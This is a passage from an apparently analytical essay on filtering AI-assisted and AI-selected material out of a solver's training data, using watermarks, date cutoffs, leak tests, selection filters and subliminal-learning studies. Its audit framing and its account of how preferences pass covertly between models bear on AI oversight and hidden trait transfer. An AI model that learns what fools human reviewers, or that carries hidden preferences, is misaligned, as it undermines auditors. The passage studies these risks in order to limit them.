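Suppose that AI tools mark 60 percent of the AI-assisted works in a collection and half of those marks survive. The filter would then catch 30 percent of those works (0.6 × 0.5) and miss 70 percent. In the earlier collection of a million documents, 240,000 of them AI-assisted, it would remove 72,000 and leave 168,000. The table assumes that the filter wrongly removes no human documents. The row for disclosures uses the rough estimate of one in seven from engineering and assumes that every disclosure survives.

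| Example | Share marked | Marks that survive | AI-assisted documents caught | Residual share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No marks | 0% | – | 0% | 24.0% |
| Disclosures in engineering | 14% | 100% | 14% | 21.4% |
| Illustration in the text | 60% | 50% | 30% | 18.1% |
| Wider marking | 90% | 50% | 45% | 14.8% |
| Wider marking, better survival | 90% | 90% | 81% | 5.7% |

Limited access to watermark detectors lowers the effective survival rate, because a mark the developer can't read is as useless as one that has disappeared. For code, both factors may be close to zero once the developer has copied the files without their history.

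Exclusion lists can still help alongside a detector. In its worst case, the pooled detector from the earlier example missed 33.8 percent of AI-assisted documents, leaving a residual share of 9.7 percent. If marks caught 30 percent of AI-assisted documents independently of the detector, the combined miss rate would be 0.7 × 0.338, or 23.7 percent, and the residual share would fall to 7.0 percent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because heavy rewriting weakens watermarks and also makes AI text harder for detectors to recognise.

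### Marks and the selection signal

These records don't normally show how many alternatives a person rejected. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A commit tag would look the same whether a programmer accepted the first suggestion or picked the best of ten. Even picoclaw's three levels describe how much of the code came from AI, not how selective the contributor was.

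A developer can use marks to find AI-assisted works, but not to measure their selection signal or to remove only the most carefully chosen ones. Like detectors, watermarks may also miss heavily rewritten work more often, because rewriting can remove the watermark.

### Admitting only work with proof of human origin

A stricter developer could use an admission list, which keeps only works that come with proof that people made them, but few human authors have such proof.

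Suppose that 2 percent of the 760,000 human documents in the same collection have acceptable proof, and that 1 percent of the 240,000 AI-assisted ones have false proof that the developer accepts. The developer would keep 15,200 human documents and 2,400 AI-assisted ones, for a residual share of 13.6 percent. This is higher than the pooled detector's worst case, even though the developer would have discarded 98 percent of the human documents. If only 0.1 percent of the AI-assisted documents had such proof, the residual share would be 1.6 percent, but the human corpus would be just as small.

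False proof that a work was made without AI is hard to rule out because no signature can show that an author never consulted one. A camera can sign a photograph when it takes it, but writing has no equivalent moment. An author could read an AI's argument on one screen and retype it on another while software recorded every keystroke, producing a genuine record of an argument adopted from an AI. An author's own statement of not using AI is no more reliable than other disclosures, and code committed without an AI tag could easily have been written with Cursor.

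An admission list would also favour people with the equipment and patience to document their work, so the small remaining corpus could be unrepresentative of the field. For older works, a reliable creation date can provide better evidence, because it can show that the work predates AI tools.

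## Models built with a date cutoff and what leaked past it

A date cutoff requires no judgement about how each document was made and no cooperation from authors, and new AI models can't make it less accurate. If every date is right, the training set contains nothing made after the cutoff.

Dates are often wrong, though. Several groups have trained language models only on text dated before a cutoff in the early twentieth century, then asked them about later events. The results show how later material gets through.

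### Collections that end before ChatGPT

In *Scientists once hoarded pre-nuclear steel; now we're hoarding pre-AI content*, Edwards (2025) describes lowbackgroundsteel.ai, a catalogue of text, images and video made before AI-generated content became common. John Graham-Cumming, a former Cloudflare executive, named it after steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which scientists value because later steel contains traces of fallout. The site links to collections held elsewhere, so a developer still has to obtain each one and check its dates.

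Much larger collections also stop at about the right time. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues assembled a pool of 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, from everything Common Crawl had archived before 2023. The pool's dates are unusually trustworthy because Common Crawl records when it copied each page, and the copied text can't have been written later. Dates given in library catalogues or at the top of web pages lack this check.

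But a pool that ends with 2022 includes the first month of ChatGPT. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a reference corpus of about 600 billion tokens that also runs to December 2022, and it applies that limit only "wherever source-side filtering is feasible".

### AI-assisted work from before 2022

A cutoff at the end of 2021 falls eleven months before ChatGPT's release and works for catalogues that record only a year. Visokay and colleagues treat web pages from before 2022 as almost free of AI text, and *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) treats a web collection from 2019 as entirely human-written.

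That is a reasonable approximation, but AI-assisted work already existed by then. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and people have published machine translations ever since. OpenAI released the full version of its language model GPT-2 in November 2019 and gave selected developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. GitHub began a limited preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, in June 2021.

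These tools left different amounts of selection signal. A translation program usually offers one version, so a user who publishes it has chosen very little. In September 2020, by contrast, the Guardian published an essay that its editors had assembled from the best parts of eight GPT-3 outputs. Copilot's first users accepted or dismissed each suggestion, and some accepted suggestions are in public code from late 2021, though probably not many, because only invited programmers had access. A developer of a programming solver could avoid nearly all of them by moving the cutoff to May 2021.

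### Talkie, a model that should stop at 1930

Much earlier cutoffs test the method well because leaks are easy to recognise. A model trained only on text from before 1931 shouldn't be able to describe the United Nations.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with a date cutoff on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In *Introducing talkie*, they describe two ways later text can get in. A modern document may be misdated in the catalogue, or an old document may contain later editorial additions, such as an introduction or footnotes, even if its catalogue date is correct for the original work.

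Levine and colleagues therefore added an anachronism filter, a classifier that scores each document by its short word sequences, and removed documents that looked too modern. Some later material still got through. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The coverage is patchy, and in one sample answer talkie gave 1937 as the end of Roosevelt's presidency and dated the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, two years late.

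Transcription can also let in later material. Old documents have to be transcribed from scans, and Levine and colleagues found that modern AI transcription tools tend to insert modern facts. A 1920s document transcribed with one of these tools would become AI-assisted work but keep its original date. This could affect a mathematics solver, since many older papers exist only as scans and their formulas are hard for conventional software to read.

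### Serials filed under their first year

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced some leaks to the documents responsible. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard Library's collections. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, and built the model's vocabulary from the old texts alone.

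TypewriterLM nevertheless answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The probable source was a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The catalogue's main date is the year of printing for an ordinary book but can be the year of the first volume for a series, so every later volume of such a series could pass the cutoff. An earlier version of the model could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because the *Journal of the House of Representatives* has a start date of 1789.

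Luo and colleagues then tested several historical models on events from before and after their cutoffs. They took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dropped those whose descriptions revealed a year, and kept the 1,744 that a modern model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, could explain and date correctly. They described each event to the historical models and asked what it was and when it happened. Gemini marked the answers in two ways. The strict mark required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, and the loose mark didn't require the year.

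| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, loose | Later events, strict | Later events, loose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, smaller tuning set | 1913 | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

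The low leak rates are hard to interpret without the figures for earlier events. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no later events, but it also recalled almost nothing from its own period, so it could have trained on plenty of later text without anyone noticing. Under the looser scoring, TypewriterLM with the larger tuning set recalled later events about 3 percent as often as earlier ones, compared with 1.7 percent for talkie, but each ratio rests on only seven to nine answers. Talkie also gave no strictly correct answer about any of 1,025 later events, although its developers had already found knowledge of the postwar world in it. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked, though the test can confirm a leak when it finds one.

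### Dates in other collections

Catalogue dates fail in similar ways elsewhere. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected 294,369 Polish documents from 1800 to 1918 and checked the records of 3,978 from the less controlled part of the Internet Archive. Thirteen were scans from lending collections that hold modern editions still in copyright, and 27 were uploads by members of the public with no statement of rights. There was nothing in the date field to show a problem with any of these 40 documents.

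The corpus also draws on an online library that files works by literary period. The library files a translation under the period of the original, so 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s got in. Kocur found 90 documents from this library that certainly date from after the cutoff, which make up 0.04 percent of the corpus. Including every work that might be later, because its author or translator lived past 1918, raises the figure to at most 0.38 percent.

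Searching the text for anachronisms helps, but it requires the judgements that a date cutoff was meant to avoid. Kocur's search had to allow for a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968 and an encyclopedia in which the scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989.

Recent technical work has versions of the serial problem too. A software project that started in 2015 may contain files from last week, and programmers can set a commit to any date. A paper that first appeared on arXiv in 2020 may have been revised in 2025. The developer needs the date of the exact version, preferably from an archive that copied it at the time.

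With that precaution, a cutoff could leave very little AI-assisted work. If 0.38 percent of a supposedly pre-2022 corpus is later text, as in Kocur's upper estimate, and 24 percent of that text is AI-assisted, as on the web in August 2026, then AI-assisted work makes up 0.0038 × 0.24, or about 0.09 percent, of the corpus. The most thorough combination of detectors in the earlier example left more, at 0.5 percent. But a cutoff discards much more of the recent human work than the detectors do, and a badly catalogued collection could leak much more than Kocur's did.

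### Stated cutoffs and measured ones

A developer might save effort by starting from an existing model with a suitable cutoff, but the stated cutoff often differs from the date when the model's knowledge ends.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. OpenAI gave July 2024 as the cutoff for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's answers got worse for news from September 2023 onward, and the cutoff stated in its own output was September 2021. Answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got worse at two dates, February 2023 and December 2024, which may reflect different stages of training.

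Models can also know facts from after their stated cutoff. In *FinCutBench* (2026), Li, Wan and colleagues asked models 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month and estimated the month when each model's accuracy reached its lower level. For GPT-6-Astra, which had a stated cutoff of 30 April 2026, the estimate was June and barely changed when they resampled the questions. For GPT-5.6-Sol, which had a stated cutoff in mid-February, the estimate was also June, but resampling gave months from March to June, so the stated date might be right. The estimates for Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash and two of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models matched their stated months.

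Even a match with the stated cutoff doesn't show when the training data ended. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data. The financial questions detected only the February date. That date is useful for judging what the model can answer, but anyone trying to keep out adopted outputs needs the July date.

A model's training data can also end at different dates for different subjects. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched the public training corpus of the open model OLMo-2 for statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. The most recent ones they found were from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

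*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using a finished model's release date as the strict upper bound on its knowledge, since that knowledge can extend a few months past the stated cutoff. This is safe as long as the model isn't updated after release. The rule would exclude almost every capable model for a solver with a 2021 cutoff, so the solver's developer would probably have to train one from scratch.

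### Later preferences from post-training

A model whose training text is all correctly dated can still learn recent preferences when its developers teach it to answer questions, as happened with Talkie.

Levine and colleagues were careful at first, taking their question-and-answer examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But talkie still followed instructions poorly, so they had it answer new prompts, used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from 2026, to judge the answers, and trained talkie to favor the ones Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. In a last round, they had talkie converse with another Claude model and trained talkie on the better conversations.

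In this loop of choosing and retraining, Claude does the choosing instead of a person. Claude's developers had tuned it to give answers that people approve of, so its ratings can pass on human preferences without a human rater. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on the modern web. Levine and colleagues hope to use historical models as judges instead.

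Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by limiting each answer in TypewriterLM's tuning data to words from a particular pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". This kept out modern vocabulary, but modern judgement still influenced which answers were chosen. For the smaller tuning set, a present-day language model ranked the candidate answers by quality, and the researchers kept the top thousand. Claude Opus then wrote questions to fit them. For the larger set, TypewriterLM learned to write the questions, but a language model decided which question-answer pairs to keep.

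A similar gap appears in a family of models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024 (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*). The researchers tuned the models on about 425,000 examples. GPT-3 had generated about 67,000 of these, and nearly all the rest came from a collection published in 2024. The researchers had GPT-4.1 reject any example that mentioned something created after 1999 or that became important only after then, but they did not screen for recent ideas of what makes a good answer.

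The models showed no knowledge of events after their cutoffs in any test. None of them named a president elected after its cutoff or correctly completed a sentence about a later event, while they got 76 of 80 earlier events right. But the "1999" model learned how to answer questions partly from the output of an AI model released in 2020.

### Old documents chosen recently

Developers usually rank the documents they collect by quality and train only on the best. Each document therefore has a selection date as well as a creation date, and a cutoff normally applies only to the creation date.

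The pool in *DataComp-LM* ends in 2022, but a classifier decides which tenth of it to keep. Li, Fang and colleagues trained the classifier to recognise text resembling two sources. One is OpenHermes 2.5, which *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes as synthetic instruction data for general-purpose assistants. The other is the top-voted answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A web page from 2015 can therefore get into the training set because it resembles AI-written answers and popular Reddit explanations.

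This is similar to a selection signal, though not one in the strict sense, because the web pages are not AI outputs. It may matter more than the selection signal in a small leak of adopted outputs. By the earlier 1/*a* limit, a filter that keeps a tenth of its documents can make one kind of document up to ten times as common, compared with up to four times when someone picks one output from four. A preference for explanations that readers like is also close to what worried Kumar and Garrabrant about audits.

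Developers have a strong reason to use such filters. Models trained on the documents this classifier selected averaged 41.0 on 22 language tests, compared with 35.7 when the classifier selected text like Wikipedia. Models trained on the pages with the highest PageRank did slightly worse than models trained without quality filtering, so a developer who wanted to avoid recent link choices might lose nothing by leaving out the PageRank filter.

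Other filters directly imitate an AI model's ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested a widely used one that rates how educational a page is from 0 to 5. They had another AI model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, which shows that the filter's scores depended partly on style.

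A filter like this could also undo some of the benefit of a date cutoff. If AI-polished text tends to score well, the filter will be more likely to keep the few misdated AI-assisted documents than the human ones. In the worst case, keeping the top-scoring tenth would raise the AI-assisted share from 0.09 percent to about 0.9 percent.

To prevent this, a developer could apply the cutoff to the selection as well as the text. Archived web snapshots preserve the links that existed in 2021, and Reddit archives preserve old votes. In the web collection used in *DeBERTa-Sentinel*, both the text and the selection predate the cutoff, because the collection consists of pages that had received at least three upvotes on Reddit by 2019. Those votes still reflect what readers liked, as do many choices in older human work, but none of the voters was choosing among answers from a modern chatbot. The developer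 would also need to train any classifier only on old examples.

### What a leak test can detect

Knowledge of later events is fairly easy to test because an event has a date and a correct answer, but a correct answer doesn't prove a leak. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models the date of a quarter and asked whether the American economy had grown by more than 2 percent. A model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1. It can't have learned those results in training, and probably benefited from general expectations about dates and periods. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compare a suspect model with models that cannot know the answers, on the same questions.

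Later preferences are much harder to test for. Luo and colleagues point out that their events would not reveal whether TypewriterLM had picked up social values from after 1913, because someone would have to elicit particular answers and judge them. Talkie's listicles were easy to notice because they looked out of place, but a preference for shorter proofs or more readable circuits would not stand out, since people had those preferences before 2022 too. To attribute such a preference to a leak, a developer would need a comparable model trained without the suspected material.

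Event tests may be especially weak for a domain-restricted solver. A model trained on circuits and proofs might not know who was president in any year, so its ignorance of recent presidents would be weak evidence about its training data. Dated technical facts would work better, such as the names of functions added to a programming library after 2021, or theorems first proved since then. The solver should also be able to answer similar questions about facts from before the cutoff. Otherwise, its failures on the later ones will be as uninformative as TimeCapsuleLLM's.

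## Measured costs of discarding recent and AI-assisted data

A developer who excludes everything made after 2021 has less text to train on and loses five years of discoveries, including those made without AI. Removing only AI-assisted work keeps recent human discoveries but loses the best recent results in fields where AI now finds them. The measured effects of smaller and older training sets differ widely between fields. The loss of AI-found results is harder to measure, but recent mathematics gives some idea of its size.

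### How much text is left

At current levels of AI-assisted work, filtering it out of the general web would remove about a quarter of the pages, plus any human work the filter caught by mistake. A date cutoff removes more but still leaves a great deal. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) draws 29 trillion tokens of cleaned English text from 114 monthly Common Crawl snapshots, dated May 2013 to July 2024, with 100 to 500 billion tokens from each. At most 31 of the snapshots date from after 2021, so at least 13.5 trillion tokens are older, though this total counts some pages more than once. For comparison, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) puts the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at about 15 trillion tokens and that of Google's Gemma 3 1B at about 2 trillion.

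Training on too little text seems to hurt a model more than training on old text. He et al. compared their models, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, against Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model of similar size, and had an automatic judge pick the better answer. The 1999 version won 12.6 percent of the comparisons and the 2024 version won 16.8 percent, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. Moving the cutoff forward 25 years raised the win rate by about 4 points but left it 33 points below parity. He et al. attribute the gap mainly to the amount of data, since Qwen had trained on about 31 times as many tokens. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data volume.

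Narrow fields have much less text, so a cutoff that barely matters for general English could leave a circuit-design solver with too few examples. OpenRTLSet found only 102,000 usable Verilog modules, even without a cutoff.

Careful selection can make up for some of the lost volume. When Öncel and colleagues gave existing models further training, 6 billion tokens of highly rated educational pages worked about as well as 40 billion tokens chosen less strictly. But the ratings came from a filter that imitates an AI model's judgement, so selecting this way brings recent preferences back in. Rewriting web pages with AI is another option, and *RePro* (2025) estimates that its method could make human text go two to three times as far. But a strict filter would have to remove the rewritten pages because they are AI-assisted.

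### Old and new web snapshots

Li and colleagues also trained a series of 3-billion-parameter models from scratch, with cutoffs roughly every two years from May 2013 to July 2024. They measured each model's perplexity (lower is better) on text from after its cutoff and compared it with the July 2024 model's perplexity on the same text.

| Later text | Average perplexity of older models, compared with the July 2024 model |
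|---|---:|
| PyTorch documentation | 22% higher |
| General web pages | 18% higher |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 16% higher |
| News sites | 11% higher |
| NumPy documentation | 2% higher |
| Answers on Stack Exchange's mathematics site | 2% lower |

The age of a snapshot matters for some subjects and not others. Old snapshots already contained plenty about the software library NumPy, which dates from 1995, but those from before 2016 predate PyTorch. For the mathematics answers, the snapshots from before February 2016 were the most useful.

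These averages include gaps of up to eleven years. Some of the difference comes from training volume, because the older models were trained on fewer tokens (110 billion for the 2013 model, compared with 220 billion for the 2024 model). Even so, the 2013 model was only slightly weaker in general ability, averaging 48.5 on 22 language tests, compared with 50.6 for the 2024 model.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found a similar contrast between fields. They trained some models on all the web text available up to a given date and others on only the last five years of it, then measured how well each predicted the next year's text. The models trained on recent text usually did better on general web pages and biomedical papers, but had no clear advantage on arXiv papers. Because the experiment discarded old text, it measures how much recency matters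 in each field, but not how much worse a model would perform if text after a cutoff date were excluded.

Perplexity probably overstates what a solver would lose without recent data. Thomas and colleagues found a sharp rise in apparent AI writing in two of their three web collections after ChatGPT's release. Training on recent text makes a model better at predicting that writing, which doesn't help a developer who wants to exclude it. But AI writing can't explain the whole effect, because the text had been changing steadily since 2013.

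Öncel and colleagues tested the value of recent text more directly, by continuing to train six existing models on web pages from after their cutoffs. The models' average score on questions about later news rose by 0.043, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their score on earlier news also rose, by 0.027, so recency may account for only about 0.016 of the gain. No model's average score across 13 general benchmarks changed by more than 0.01.

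### Software libraries

In programming, a solver may call a function that has since changed or disappeared. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It separated functions that stayed the same in every version from those that developers had added, removed or altered. The functions that changed made up between 33 and 71 percent of each library.

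Among models whose cutoffs fell within the period covered, scores on the changing functions dropped 4.8 points across releases from before the cutoff and a further 8.3 points for releases after it. Scores on the unchanged functions stayed flat. The 8.3-point drop is a reasonable estimate of how much a cutoff lowers scores over a short period, and a solver with a 2021 cutoff would have missed several more years of changes.

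Including recent data would recover only part of this loss. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a cutoff of December 2025, later than every version in the test, but it still did worse on functions that change between versions, especially in the newest releases. Cipollone and colleagues think this is because little code using those releases existed when the models were trained.

A library that first appeared after the cutoff is a harder case, since the solver has no older version to use instead. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) describes coding tests for this situation, built on two libraries first released in 2024. A circuit solver may be less affected than a Python solver because Verilog changes slowly, and its last separate standard dates from 2005.

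### Mathematics

Old theorems stay true, so old data should harm a mathematics solver less. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on questions from mathematics and physics papers that appeared between May 2023 and June 2025. Accuracy averaged 2.2 percentage points higher on papers from after the models' cutoffs than on earlier ones.

The way the questions were written limits what this result can show. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from the papers into questions that had a single definite answer and required at least five steps of reasoning. Another model removed trivial and duplicate questions, and people then rejected 47 of the remaining 1,690. Only 1,098 of the 20,277 papers yielded a usable question, and a paper that mainly introduced a new theory would rarely have qualified.

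Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler questions, made by blanking out phrases in the abstracts of 400 of the same papers. Three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the later papers. With abstracts from an earlier study's papers, the drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points. They concluded that o4-mini's rewriting had disguised the papers so well that models could no longer draw on their memory of them. Rewriting also removed a clear decline on a well-known set of programming problems.

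The absence of a decline suggests that training on a paper gives little help with a reworded problem from it, which is reassuring for a developer who has to discard recent papers. It doesn't prove that older training data is harmless in mathematics. None of the questions came from more than 20 months after a model's cutoff, and each contained what the model needed to solve it, whereas a working mathematician often needs a recent theorem that the problem doesn't mention.

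### Molecular structures

AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, is an example of a very useful model with an old cutoff. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs trained it on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by 30 September 2021. For one test, they trained a version with a cutoff two years earlier and gave it 428 proteins with small molecules attached, all from structures released in 2021 or later. They reported in *Nature* in 2024 that this version placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms of its measured position in about three quarters of cases.

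The test doesn't measure how much better a model with newer structures would have done. The loss from leaving those structures out is likely to be greatest for molecules unlike any measured before the cutoff. AlphaFold 3's training data also included structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold. A strict filter would remove those as AI-made, although nobody had selected them individually.

### The Riemann hypothesis

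The evidence that mathematics ages well comes mostly from before AI began settling famous problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the 17-million-line Lean proof as correct the next day. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed a 76,000-line version and the proof of a more general hypothesis.

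*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes another case, in which Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in the same month. This problem in complexity theory had been open since the 1970s. These proofs also come with Lean versions.

A date cutoff would exclude all of these proofs, and so would a strict provenance filter. The filter would catch them most reliably, because everyone involved has said that AI did much of the work. An unimportant paper by someone who didn't disclose using AI would be more likely to get through. These proofs would be a tiny share of the files, but without them a mathematics solver would be missing some of the most important results in its field.

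### The theorem without the proof

A developer could give the solver the result without the AI-written text. One line could state that every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, with a note that Lean has checked a proof.

That line would recover a good deal. For decades, mathematicians have published theorems that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true. A solver trained on pre-2022 papers would know many of them and could now use them without the condition. The generalized Riemann hypothesis would be just as useful. For example, Gary Miller's fast 1976 test for prime numbers relies on it.

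But the line leaves out how the proof works, and the methods in a major proof often help with other problems. For a solver meant to find new proofs, the missing methods may be the greater loss. The developer could also add the proof's intermediate theorems as bare statements, which would show its main steps but not the arguments for them. For other results, even the main statement may depend on definitions that an AI wrote.

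The selection signal in the Riemann hypothesis line would be close to zero, because the old papers make it obvious that mathematicians had considered the problem important for more than a century. A longer list could carry more. If a person chose 100 statements from 10,000 that Lean had checked, the choice could carry at most about 800 bits, or 100 bytes. It would mostly reveal which theorems people find important, and that matters less for an audit than knowing what makes a bad argument look convincing.

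The developer could reduce the signal further with a fixed rule, such as including every problem from a list published before 2022 that now has a checked answer, whatever the answer is. Some signal would remain because AI companies chose which problems to attempt.

Another compromise is to keep the proof but remove its style. Software could delete the comments, replace the names with numbers and convert each step into the low-level form that Lean checks. The structure of the argument would remain, along with any human preferences that influenced it, such as Alpöge's guidance. This may be a good tradeoff for a proof that people published because it passed the checker, but less so for one they chose for its elegance.

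### Looking up recent facts

A solver with old training data can also consult recent documents while it works, and it will often have to, because recent facts are hard to guess. *FutureBench* (2026) tested models on 1,802 questions about events after the models' training cutoffs, and they answered few correctly without supplied text.

Giving a model documentation considerably improves its code. Cipollone and colleagues found that a description of the required function, with the function's name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Stating only the library's version made almost no difference. However, a model may not detect that its knowledge is out of date. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks and never used it.

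Supplying the documentation automatically would therefore be safer than waiting for the solver to request it. The developer could also run the solver's code against the library version in use, which would catch many outdated calls. The benchmark in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) runs code against both old and new versions.

Open web access would defeat much of the purpose of filtering, because the solver could read about people, including whoever audits its work. A fixed collection of manuals and checked theorems would be safer. Much recent documentation is AI-assisted, so the solver would still see some AI outputs that people chose to use, but it would not retain them permanently unless the developer later trained on records of its work.

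### New human work

Paying experts to write new material is most promising where a small amount has a large effect. Thomas and colleagues trained a model to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities, using a fixed number of expert-labelled examples. When all the examples came from the most recent year, the model's accuracy the following year averaged 2.6 points higher than when they came from all earlier years.

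Replacing a large corpus with commissioned writing is unrealistic. An expert who writes 5,000 tokens a day would need about 870 years of full-time work to produce a billion tokens. Commissioned writers might also consult AI unless someone supervised them. And because they write for a buyer who decides what to accept, a solver could learn about human approval from their work even if it contained no adopted AI outputs.

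### Problems that software can make and check

Where software can check answers, it can also produce large amounts of training data. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) learned from 100 million machine-generated theorems and proofs, with no human proofs, and solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. A solver could practise on such problems and keep whatever passed the checker. It could also look for its own proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though a weaker system would probably have little chance, given the length of the known proof.

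This remedy adds no selection signal if people don't choose among the accepted answers. The developer should avoid using a chatbot tuned on human ratings to write the problems. Deciding which kinds of problem to generate still takes some human judgement, but far less than picking individual proofs.

In mathematics, machine-generated problems are a good substitute for the lost volume of training data, and for some of the lost methods if the model rediscovers them while solving the problems. They can't supply facts that don't follow from what the model has already learned, such as which functions PyTorch added last year or how a newly discovered protein folds.

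## Model experiments: what is learned about people with and without adopted outputs

Nobody seems to have trained matched solvers with and without adopted outputs and then tested what each had learned about people. A clear answer would require at least three solvers, one trained on circuits that engineers picked from an AI program's output, one on circuits drawn at random from the same output, and one on human-made circuits. Each would then predict which of two new circuits an engineer would keep, and which faulty circuits a reviewer would miss. If the solver trained on picked circuits predicted better than the one trained on random circuits, the selection signal would be the likely reason.

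Nobody has run this experiment yet, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have passed preferences from one model to another through unrelated data, measured how much human-made work reveals about its makers, and tried to keep knowledge of whole subjects out of models.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pick up a preference from unrelated data. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student named owls more than 60 percent of the time when asked for its favourite animal, compared with 12 percent before training. They called this effect subliminal learning and found that it also occurs with code and written-out reasoning.

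A solver could be exposed to this even if nobody had chosen between outputs, because tuning on human ratings gives an AI tool preferences, and the tool's circuits might pass them on without any visible sign. Reading the data is unlikely to reveal them. When Cloud and colleagues asked a language model to work out the teacher's preference from the number lists, it did about as well as guessing.

Human writing that an AI has only polished may still carry some of the AI's preferences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a preference for a certain animal paraphrased text without changing its meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised student models' preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

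The student doesn't always learn exactly what the teacher preferred. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that when a teacher had a favourite city, animal or colour, the student also came to favour similar ones more, and that some other trait often increased more than the teacher's own. This happened with several kinds of data, including Python code and solutions to mathematics problems.

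### How closely related the models must be

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for how a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from numbers the teacher writes. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. Telling a model to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding a vector that makes it favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar vector, and with it a liking for cats. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the vector in the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

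On this account, the effect should be weak between unrelated models, because each model represents cats in its own way. That would help the developer of a solver, because the solver would normally be unrelated to the AI tools whose outputs end up in its data.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They repeated the number experiment many times with different training settings. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student had, and the median rise in those students' probability of naming the animal.

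| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
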